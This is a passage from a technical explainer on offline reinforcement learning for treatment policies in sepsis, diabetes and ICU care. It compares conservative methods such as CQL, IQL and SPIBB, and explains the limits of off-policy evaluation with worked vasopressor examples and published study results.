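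$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\nu(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

The reduction grows as the probability $\mu$ that clinicians chose the action shrinks. For an action they never took, the squared-error term disappears and, if $\nu$ is fixed, the value can fall without limit.

For simplicity, let $\nu$ give each of the four options a probability of 0.25, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. The estimated value of no drug falls from 1.00 to 0.10, and that of the high dose from 0.80 to 0.57. The medium dose rises slightly to 0.77 and the low dose to 0.76, so CQL recommends the medium dose. The most widely used version of CQL gives more weight in $\nu$ to actions with high current estimates, which concentrates the penalty on those actions.

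The values of the two common doses went up, so CQL does not underestimate every action. Kumar and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the average estimated value of the policy's own actions is a lower bound on the policy's true value.

### Learning only from recorded choices

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an action that is missing from the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values than to low ones. IQL fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of the recorded actions by minimising

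$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

and then updates the Q-values with $r+\gamma V(s')$. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average, which is the value of the clinicians' own policy. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action, however few patients received it. In the example, $V$ is 0.73 at $\tau=0.5$, 0.75 at 0.7, 0.78 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

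IQL obtains a policy in a separate step, by imitating the recorded choices with extra weight on those that did better than $V$. In a single state this gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours high estimates more strongly. With $\beta=3$, the share of patients who get no drug rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, and with $\beta=10$ it rises to 28%. IQL therefore solves the problem of treatments with no examples but offers little protection against those with five. Kostrikov and colleagues did consider lucky outcomes, and they average over what happens after each action before taking the expectile. But an average over five patients can still be lucky.

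### Copying clinicians where examples are few

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses the number of examples. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from an existing policy, which in medicine is the clinicians' practice. If an action has fewer than $N_{\min}$ examples in a state, the new policy gives it the same probability as clinicians did:

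$$\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\quad\text{if } N(s,a)<N_{\min}$$

All the remaining probability goes to the highest-value action that has enough examples. With a minimum of 20 examples, the new policy gives no drug to 2.5% of patients, a high dose to 7.5% and a medium dose to the other 90%.

A variant of SPIBB allows the policy to use a rare action less often than clinicians did, but never more often. If the five patients without the drug had all died, standard SPIBB would still withhold it from 2.5% of patients, whereas the variant would never withhold it. The variant has no formal safety guarantee, but Laroche and colleagues found it even safer than the standard version in their experiments.

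SPIBB assumes that the existing policy is known, but a hospital has to estimate its clinicians' policy from the same records. A policy that assigns unusual treatments at random would also be hard to justify in patient care.

The table below compares the results. The last column is the value that each method passes back to earlier decisions.

| Method | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | No drug | Value passed back |
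|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 10 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 11.3% | 27.9% | 0.75 |
| SPIBB, minimum 20 | 0% | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.76 |

All four methods stop the inflated value of 1.00 from spreading to earlier steps, but their policies differ. Suppose the true survival rate is 60% without the drug and the other three estimates are correct. Then 72% of patients would survive under the clinicians' policy, compared with 75% under BCQ, CQL or SPIBB and 70% under IQL with these settings.

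### What pessimism can guarantee

These methods are practical forms of *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of actions in proportion to how little data supports them. Theorists usually study a more direct form that subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ from each estimate. The update in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) amounts to

$$Q_h(s,a)=\Big[\,\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big]-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

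where $h$ is the step, $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\hat p$ is the transition probability in the data and $V_{h+1}$ is the estimated value of the next state. A simple penalty in the example is $1/\sqrt n$ for an action with $n$ patients, which is at least two standard errors of a survival rate. The adjusted values are 0.61 for the low dose, 0.62 for the medium dose, 0.54 for the high dose and 0.55 for no drug. The medium dose wins narrowly.

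Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved how well such a learner performs. Their proof starts from the error $\iota_h(s,a)$, the correct one-step value of an action minus its estimated value. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$-\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)]$$

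if it always takes the action with the highest estimate. The sum over $\hat\pi$ is where lucky treatments do their damage. An overestimated action has a negative $\iota$, and the learned policy seeks out such actions, so this part of the loss can be large. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, however, no estimate is too high, and $\iota$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma$. The sum over $\hat\pi$ can then no longer add to the loss, which leaves

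$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The guarantee depends only on the penalties along the path of the best policy, $\pi^*$, so having little data on other treatments doesn't weaken it. The argument also works with any policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learner can do nearly as well as the best policy that the data covers well.

In the example, the learner is guaranteed to do at most 26 percentage points worse than giving everyone a medium dose, and at most 89 points worse than giving no drug. The second guarantee rules out very little because it is based on only five patients. If giving no drug is the best option, the method may miss it.

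Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe coverage with a single number,

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

where $d$ is how often a policy visits a state and takes an action there. If clinicians already follow the best policy, $C^*$ is 1. With $N$ recorded decisions and $S$ states, the loss of a pessimistic learner shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{SC^*/N}$, apart from a factor for the length of the decision process. In a single state, $C^*$ is 1 divided by the clinicians' probability of the best action, so it is 3.3 if the medium dose is best and 40 if no drug is best. Reaching the same accuracy would take 12 times as many patients in the second case.

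Rashidinejad and colleagues also found that copying clinicians' most common choice is better than pessimism when there is only one state and clinicians choose the best action more than half the time. This is because the chance of error from copying falls exponentially with the number of patients. In the example, copying would mean giving the low dose and ignoring the survival rates. But this requires knowing in advance that clinicians are usually right, which is often what researchers want to find out.

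The guarantee requires that, with high probability, the penalty is larger than the error for every state and action. This is easiest to ensure when values are stored in a table or follow a simple linear model. It is much harder with neural networks, and Kumar and colleagues note that methods based on estimated uncertainty have generally performed poorly offline because those estimates need to be very accurate. A penalty can also be larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based on the full range of possible rewards overly pessimistic, and favours ones that adapt to how much outcomes vary.

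Jin and colleagues call their other assumption *compliance*. It requires the reward and next state in the records to depend only on the recorded state and action, in the same way as they would under a new policy. Clinicians may choose treatments by any method as long as this holds, but a hidden confounder violates it.

Even when both assumptions hold, a safety guarantee can require far more data than the records contain. Laroche and colleagues build on an earlier result that gives the number of examples each combination of state and action needs before the best policy in the estimated model is safe. For a problem the size of the AI Clinician's, with 750 states, 25 actions, a discount of 0.99 and returns between −1 and +1, the formula requires about 4 billion examples per combination to guarantee a loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The AI Clinician's records contain about 240,000 decisions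 in total. In practice, researchers choose a much smaller minimum by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), for example, uses 10.

### Constraints that are too tight or too loose

The right strength for a constraint depends on facts that may not be clear from the records. In the example, CQL recommends the medium dose only if $\alpha$ is between about 0.03 and 0.12. Below that range, it recommends no drug because the penalty is too small to offset five lucky survivals. Above it, CQL recommends the low dose, the clinicians' usual choice, although the 60 patients on the medium dose did better. Doubling the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty also shifts the recommendation to the low dose.

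Results on simulated robots show both problems. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL did worse on two robots as the share of random actions in its data rose. In the other direction, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting IQL's expectile too high cut its total return by 16.2%.

A constrained method can do more than copy the logging policy. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on data that mixed an expert's actions with random ones, and it scored between 91 and 111 on three robots, where 100 is expert level. Behaviour cloning, which only copies the logging policy, scored between 1 and 10. When all the data came from an expert, the two methods' scores were much closer on two of the three robots. CQL did better on the mixed data because it used outcomes to separate good actions from bad ones, which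 is possible only if the data contains enough of both.

Adding patients loosens some constraints but not others. If the example had 2,000 patients instead of 200, with the same proportions and survival rates, 50 patients would have gone without the drug and all 50 would have survived. SPIBB with a minimum of 20 would now use this strong evidence, and so would a learner with the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty. BCQ would still exclude the option of withholding the drug, and CQL would still value it at 0.10, because both depend on the share of clinicians' choices and not on the number of patients. Kumar and colleagues point out that a larger dataset needs a smaller $\alpha$, but someone has to make that change. A fixed setting can hide the real benefit of a treatment that is rare but well documented.

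### Imbalanced choices in diabetes care

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) tested this trade-off on records in which a few actions account for most decisions. The records covered 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, a doctor could keep the prescription unchanged, raise or lower its doses, or add one of ten kinds of drug. Doctors chose the most common action at 64.0% of visits and the rarest at 0.01%.

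The most common action was to leave treatment unchanged, which doctors did at 51.2% of visits where HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was above the target of 7%. Nambiar and colleagues suggest this may reflect clinical inertia, where doctors fail to step up treatment because they lack time or expertise. The reward was +1 for reaching the target by the next visit, −2 for severe low blood sugar and −4 for complications or death.

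Researchers compared conservative Q-learning (CQL) at five strengths with DDQN, a form of Q-learning with no offline safeguards. They also resampled the data so that rare actions appeared more often. The most aggressive resampling gave all 13 actions the same number of examples. They estimated each policy's value with importance sampling, which reweights recorded patients by how likely the new policy was to make the same choices.

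| Policy | Agrees with doctors | Steps up treatment when HbA1c is above 7% | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.74 |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.06 |
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.65 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.53 |
| CQL, equalised data | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.72 |

With the strongest penalty, CQL kept the doctors' habit and stepped up treatment slightly less often than they did. DDQN's choices almost never matched theirs. DDQN also followed the four prescribing rules less often, in 88.1% to 94.3% of cases, compared with 98.7% to 99.7% for CQL with the strongest penalty. One of the rules is against starting a sulphonylurea, a drug that lowers blood sugar, in patients over 70. Equalising the data made CQL much more active, but it then followed this rule in only 93.1% of cases.

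Resampling weakens CQL's pessimism about the actions with the least evidence. Repeating an action's examples $w$ times raises its share of the data by the same factor, which shrinks the penalty on that action. The rarest action appeared in about 130 visits, and equalising the data raised its frequency by a factor of 776. The algorithm then treats it as a common choice, although the copies add no information about whether it works.

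The estimated values are not enough to tell which setting is best. Nambiar and colleagues trained each version on only three random splits of the data, with standard deviations from 0.4 to 3.5, and they selected the models using the same kind of estimate. In a second experiment, on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, CQL's estimated value was 0.175 at full strength, 0.203 with α at 0.1 and 0.210 with equalised data. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations. The estimated value of the clinicians' own choices was 0.095. With a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, that would mean about 45% of patients died, whereas about 10% died in a similar cohort with a 48-hour definition of death. Discounting can explain only a small part of this gap.

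The measure of stepping up treatment also has a weakness, because it counts every increase in treatment above 7% as appropriate. A doctor who leaves a prescription alone may have learned that the patient is not taking the tablets, or is too frail for a strict target. Nambiar and colleagues list patient preferences among the reasons for apparently poor choices. It is hard to tell such cases from inertia using the records, so neither a high nor a low rate of agreement with doctors is good in itself.

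### Comparisons from 2026

More recent clinical work has not settled which method to use. The master's thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026) compared behaviour cloning, CQL and BCQ on 54,551 intensive-care stays, with hourly decisions and a reward for short-term stability. It grouped vasopressor doses into numbered bins, and the average bin number was 0.76 for both clinicians and CQL, 0.77 for behaviour cloning and 2.10 for BCQ.

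CQL stayed close to imitation, and its estimated value was nearly the same as behaviour cloning's. BCQ used far more vasopressor, even though it is designed to stay within recorded practice. This can happen because BCQ does not favour more common actions over less common ones once both pass its threshold. But Chun trained BCQ for 10,000 steps and CQL for 100,000, so the difference may be due to BCQ's shorter training.

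*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied CQL to steroid treatment in 3,070 patients, with one decision per day for up to seven days. The learned policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day, it recommended them for 55.4% of patients, while clinicians gave them to 62.8%. In a second database of 372 patients, the figures were 21.5% and 46.5%.

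Zhang and colleagues report an estimated value of 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the clinicians, but the clinicians' figure is too high to be correct if the final reward reflects deaths in hospital. That reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of patients died, so it averaged 0.23. Optional rewards for daily improvement could add at most 0.15 per day, so the average total would be below 1.3 even if every patient earned the maximum on all seven days. With an error of more than 0.5 in the clinicians' value, the difference of 0.10 between the two policies is hard to interpret.

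The study also excluded patients who had no record of steroid treatment. "No steroid today" is still a common action, so CQL should penalise it only lightly. But a policy that repeats this action every day produces a course of care that no patient in the study had from admission to discharge. The penalty can remain small even then, because CQL checks support for each decision separately rather than for the whole sequence.

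### Common treatments can have misleading values

Pessimism protects against errors that come from having too few patients. Hidden confounding can distort an estimate based on any number of them.

In the earlier example of patients who look gravely ill at the bedside, survival in the records is 66% with a vasopressor and 74% without it, although the drug helps everyone. If each group has 5,000 patients, the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty is only 0.014. The adjusted values are then 0.65 with the drug and 0.73 without it, so the learner recommends withholding the drug. If hospitals followed this advice, 65% of patients would survive, compared with 70% under the clinicians' own choices and 75% if everyone got the drug.

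The other methods make the same mistake. Clinicians gave the drug half the time and withheld it half the time, so both options pass BCQ's threshold. CQL's penalty is zero for both if the comparison distribution is uniform, and IQL gives extra weight to withholding the drug. Both options have far more examples than any minimum SPIBB would use, so SPIBB withholds the drug from all patients. Its guarantee of safe improvement depends on the estimated outcomes being correct apart from sampling error, and here they are not.

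The pessimistic value of 0.73 should be a lower bound, but it is above the true value of 0.65 because the data violate compliance. The records show what happened to patients from whom clinicians chose to withhold the drug, while the new policy would withhold it from everyone. Collecting more records makes this worse in one respect, because it shrinks the penalty but not the bias. Subtracting a larger penalty would not change which option ranks higher if the penalty were the same for both.

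The steroid study may have this problem. Clinicians often reserve steroids for patients whose shock persists despite vasopressors. The 17 variables in the study's states do not include the vasopressor dose, although a general score for organ failure captures part of it. If patients on steroids were sicker than their recorded states suggest, steroids would look less useful than they are, and a policy that used them less would look better. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with both this explanation and a real benefit from giving fewer steroids.

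Copying clinicians' probabilities does not fully avoid the problem, because it reproduces how often they gave a treatment but not which patients they gave it to. Suppose half of patients are gravely ill, but the recorded state does not show which ones. A drug raises survival from 50% to 70% in the gravely ill and lowers it from 90% to 80% in the others. If clinicians treat 80% of the gravely ill and 20% of the others, 77% of patients survive. A policy based only on the recorded state matches the clinicians' overall treatment rate by giving the drug to half of all patients at random, but only 72.5% survive.

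## Can a new policy be scored without treating anyone?

Before a hospital tries a learned policy on patients, someone has to estimate how well it would do, usually from past records alone. Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate, but it can be badly wrong even for the clinicians' own policy, as it was in the sepsis experiment by Nambiar and colleagues.

### Reweighting recorded patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment is likely under the target policy. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under the target policy $\pi$ is

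$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The probability under the logging policy $\mu$ has the same form, with $\mu$ in place of $\pi$. Dividing the first by the second cancels everything that depends on the disease and leaves only the treatment choices:

$$\rho_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If $G$ is a patient's total discounted reward, the value of the target policy is the average of $\rho_{1:T}\,G$ over patients treated by clinicians. Ordinary importance sampling estimates it from $n$ patients:

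$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho^{(i)}_{1:T}\,G^{(i)}$$

In the earlier example of 200 patients and four vasopressor options, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and clinicians chose the medium dose 30% of the time. To score a policy of giving everyone that dose, importance sampling gives each of the 60 patients who received it a weight of 1/0.3, or 3.33, and everyone else a weight of 0. Since 45 of the 60 survived, the estimate is 45 × 3.33 / 200 = 0.75. For a policy of withholding the drug, the five survivors each get a weight of 40, and the estimate is 1.00 because of the same lucky result that misled Q-learning.

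The ordinary estimate is right on average, but it depends on how many patients happen to match. If chance had put 72 patients on the medium dose and 54 had survived, the survival rate would still be 75%, but the estimate would be 0.90. *Weighted* importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i\rho^{(i)}_{1:T}\,G^{(i)}}{\sum_i\rho^{(i)}_{1:T}}$$

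This gives 0.75, and the estimate can never fall outside the range of recorded outcomes. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows. If only one patient has any weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

A third version, *per-decision* importance sampling, uses the fact that later choices can't change an earlier reward. It weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point:

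$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho^{(i)}_{1:t}\,r^{(i)}_t$$

The per-decision estimate helps in diabetes, where every visit can bring a reward. In the usual sepsis setup, the only reward comes at the end, so it is identical to the ordinary estimate.

In a 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their sepsis patients 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and scoring it on the rest. Rewards ran from −100 to +100, but the unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. The weighted estimates looked realistic. The researchers still treat the spread of the unweighted estimates as a warning about the weighted ones, because both depend on the same few patients.

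### How many patients are left?

A deterministic policy recommends one action in each state, so a patient has a weight above zero only if clinicians made the recommended choice at every step. The table shows how quickly the number of such patients falls over 18 steps, using the AI Clinician's 17,083 patients as an example.

| Chance that clinicians make the recommended choice at each step | Share of patients who match throughout | Expected matches among 17,083 |
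|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 262,144 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 614 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 2,564 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 6,786 |

When weights vary between patients, a count of matches isn't enough. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the vasopressor example, it is 60 for the medium dose, 5 for withholding the drug, and 71 for the policy that SPIBB produced, which gives 90% of patients the medium dose and otherwise copies clinicians.

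Scoring a new policy on past records often leaves very little usable data. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues report an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy scored on 3,855 patients. A stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), was left with 94 of 44,894. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because more of the data can be used to score policies close to the clinicians' own.

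But a large effective sample size doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose a policy gives 10% of patients a treatment that clinicians never used and otherwise follows the clinicians. Every recorded patient then has the same weight, 0.9, so the effective sample size equals the full sample, even though the records contain nothing about a tenth of the policy's choices. The gap can be detected from the average weight, which is 0.9 when it should be close to 1.

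Patients whose care matches the new policy throughout also tend to have had short stays. If the chance of a match is 0.7 at each step, a five-step stay is about 100 times as likely to match throughout as an 18-step stay. Short stays include quick recoveries and early deaths, so matched patients can differ a lot from the rest. The same problem affects studies that compare patients whose care matched a policy with those whose care did not. Importance weights correct for it on average, but not in a sample where no long stay matches. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used a version of importance weighting that compares weights only among stays of the same length, then combines the results according to how common each length is.

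Researchers often soften a deterministic policy so that fewer patients have a weight of zero. They typically give the recommended action a probability of 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other 24 actions. This adds less information than it seems to, because a patient with one mismatch counts only about 1/2,400 as much as a patient with none, if clinicians' probabilities are the same. When no patient's treatment matches the policy throughout, the estimate depends on the few patients with the fewest mismatches, so it describes a different policy from the one proposed.

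### Estimating the clinicians' probabilities

The calculations so far assume that the logging policy is known. Hospitals don't record the probability that a clinician would choose each dose, so researchers have to estimate it, and any error in the estimates multiplies from step to step, as the weights do.

Suppose clinicians make a certain choice with probability 0.5 at each of 18 steps. If that probability is estimated as 0.45, a patient whose treatment matches the new policy at every step gets a weight 6.7 times too large. If it is estimated as 0.55, the weight is 5.6 times too small. Two patients who should count equally could therefore differ in weight by a factor of 37 because of errors of five percentage points. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error in the weights only if it is the same for every patient.

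Raghu and colleagues measured the effect in a simple simulation in which an agent moves around a map for 15 steps, with five possible moves. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the estimated value of a policy by more than 50%.

They then compared ways of estimating clinicians' choices among the 25 sepsis treatments. A neural network did worst for the sickest patients, the smallest group. The distance between its predicted probabilities and the reference was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up what clinicians did for similar patients. This comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method because the reference was also an average over similar patients. But the method also did better in a separate test, where the researchers divided real patients into two groups and used one to predict the average reward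 of the other. With a random division, its mean squared error was 2.48, compared with 4.04 for the neural network.

Estimated probabilities sometimes give a more accurate score than the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the logging policy from the same data used for evaluation often reduced the error. In the sample with 72 medium-dose patients, for example, the true probability of 0.3 led to an ordinary estimate of 0.90. Using the observed share, 0.36, instead gives 54 / 0.36 / 200 = 0.75, because it corrects for the chance excess of medium doses. This works if the model describes the clinicians' choices well, which is easy in one state but hard across dozens of continuous measurements.

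Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried calibration as a remedy on sepsis records, adjusting predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. This pushed more probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest importance weights even larger. They also found that a model's smallest probabilities, which produce the largest weights, tended to have the largest errors.

### Fitting a separate Q-function

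Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the long product of weights. It learns a Q-function for the target policy by repeatedly updating

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

and then averages the policy's value over patients' first states. The policy stays fixed, so the update takes an average over the policy's own actions instead of searching for the highest value. A patient whose treatment departs from the policy at one step can still provide information about every other step.

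FQE needs a Q-function flexible enough to represent the result of each update. It also needs records with enough examples of the policy's actions, or else the function must extrapolate. An error at a late step passes back to earlier ones, as in the error equation of Fujimoto and colleagues. FQE also relies on the Markov property, and dividing a stay into four-hour steps can break it. Importance sampling doesn't need this property if its probabilities account for all the history that clinicians used.

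The Q-function from training is a poor substitute because the policy favours actions whose values the function overestimates, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good actions. Pessimistic methods such as CQL can instead underestimate these values.

A second Q-function isn't enough if it is trained on the same patients. In the vasopressor example, FQE would use the same five survivors and again assign a value of 1.00 to the policy of withholding the drug. With new patients, the estimate would on average equal the true survival rate, assuming the data meet FQE's other requirements.

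Fitting a new function for each policy is now common. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which compares policies for giving insulin in intensive care, trains one FQE model for each learned policy and another for the clinicians. The clinicians' model is a useful check because its estimate can be compared with the recorded rewards. Even if that estimate is accurate, the estimate for a policy that often chooses differently from the clinicians can still be wrong.

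### Combining the two methods

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with a prediction from a Q-function and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_i)+\rho_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. The term in the inner brackets is the gap between a patient's real outcome and the predicted one.

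Suppose the Q-function predicts a survival rate of 0.85 for the medium dose when the true rate is 0.75. With the correct weight of 3.33 for each of the 60 patients, the correction averages −0.10 and the estimate is 0.75. If the Q-function is right and the weights are wrong, the gaps between actual and predicted survival average zero and the estimate is still 0.75. So the method needs only one of its two parts to be correct. If both are wrong, the errors multiply. If the probability of receiving the medium dose is estimated as 0.1 instead of 0.3, the correction is −0.30 and the estimate falls to 0.55, which is further from the truth than the Q-function's 0.85.

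For a whole stay, the calculation works backwards from the last step:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\Big(r_t+\gamma\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Doubly robust methods multiply each correction by the weights from all earlier steps, so the long products of weights reappear. Riachi and colleagues note that these methods therefore still depend on the effective sample size.

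The experiment by Raghu and colleagues shows how large the errors can be with real patients. The researchers divided the patients either at random or so that one group contained only those who never received vasopressors. The table gives each method's mean squared error when clinicians' choices are estimated by the nearest-neighbour method.

| Division of patients | Fitted Q-function alone | Weighted importance sampling | Weighted doubly robust |
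|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 2.48 | 2.04 |
| By vasopressor use | 3.87 | 2.04 | 3.90 |

The combination did not outperform the better of its two parts in either case. Noisy weights made a good prediction worse in the random division, and the weights failed to correct a poor prediction in the other. That second comparison also changed the patients as well as the policy, because patients who never receive vasopressors tend to be healthier, and reweighting recorded treatments cannot fully adjust for that.

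Some newer methods keep the weights but drop the product. *Marginalised* importance weighting uses the ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^\mu(s,a)$, which compares how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there. It requires the Markov property and an estimate of the ratio. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a step that corrects the estimated ratios. On two sets of benchmarks that don't involve patients, the average error in policy value fell from 2.99 to 0.71 (D4RL) and from 0.176 to 0.110 (balancing a pole on a cart).

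### Tests with known answers

A simulator can run a policy and calculate its true value, so researchers can see which estimates were right. In the best-known test in medicine, *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on a sepsis simulator, varying the size of the neural network and how long and how fast it learned. They scored every policy on 10,000 separate simulated stays and repeated the experiment ten times. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the scores put the policies in exactly the right order.

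| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation with a model fitted to the records | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| Q-values from training | Below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method ranked policies less well than either of its components. Its top choice was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best available policy, on a scale where death is −1 and survival is +1. All the main methods usually ranked a nearly optimal policy in their top five.

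FQE takes a lot of computation because it needs new models for each policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using importance sampling to select a shortlist and FQE to rank it. A shortlist of 24 policies did at least as well as running FQE on all 96, except when only 500 stays were available for scoring. They also mention a comparison on simulated control tasks in which no marginalised method ranked policies better than FQE.

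These results are good evidence against trusting training Q-values, but they come from favourable conditions. The simulated clinicians chose among eight treatments completely at random, which gives broad coverage and rules out hidden confounding. When Tang and Wiens used data from clinicians who nearly always made the best choice, the selected policies were slightly worse. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate values. The fitted model gave almost every policy a score near zero but still ordered them reasonably well. A hospital needs to know whether the best policy improves on current care, and a ranking of candidates doesn't show that.

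EpiCare, a simulator that Hargrave and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows tests on more than one disease. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) says that each version of the simulator has its own disease stages, symptoms and treatment effects. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that choosing treatments at random scored an average of −3.90 across eight versions, but the results ranged widely, from −19.36 to 7.40. An evaluation method that works on one simulated disease, such as the sepsis model above, may not work on another.

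EpiCare's standard-of-care policy is also closer to a real doctor's behavior than random choice is. It estimates how well each treatment works and updates the estimate after trying it, so its next choice depends on earlier responses. A model of the logging policy that uses only current symptoms would get the probability of each treatment choice wrong. Hanna and colleagues found that including earlier steps in the model can reduce the error in the new policy's score in large samples, even when the true logging policy uses only the current state.

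### Random treatment that seems to beat doctors

The true value of an untried policy on real patients is unknown, but some policies are so simple that they should never rank first. Luo and colleagues used several of these as a check on MIMIC-III sepsis records, including random treatment, no treatment and the maximum dose for everyone. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 patient groups, with three reward designs and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. These provide less evidence than 17,550 independent evaluations would, because they all used the same test patients or a subset of them, and four of the nine measures were versions of weighted importance sampling.

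One of the rewards subtracts points at each step according to how ill the patient is, so values are negative and higher is better. The clinicians' recorded average was −4.39. These are some of the estimates for other policies:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No treatment | −4.58 | −1.55 |
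| Copying clinicians with a neural network | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN, a form of Q-learning without offline safeguards | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Weighted importance sampling gives random treatment a higher estimate than the clinicians, the copying policy or CQL. Another simple rule, labelled "weight", has the highest estimate, −3.78, although its choices almost never agree with the clinicians'. BCQ and no treatment have exactly the same estimate, which would happen if the same one or two patients carried nearly all the weight for both.

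The doubly robust estimates are even harder to believe. They imply that never treating anyone would cut the clinicians' penalty by 65%, and that giving everyone the maximum dose would cut it by 96%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the method failed because both the estimated logging policy and the Q-function had errors. With rewards based mainly on survival, the Q-function's largest errors were at high Q-values, probably because it had not learned to predict which patients would die.

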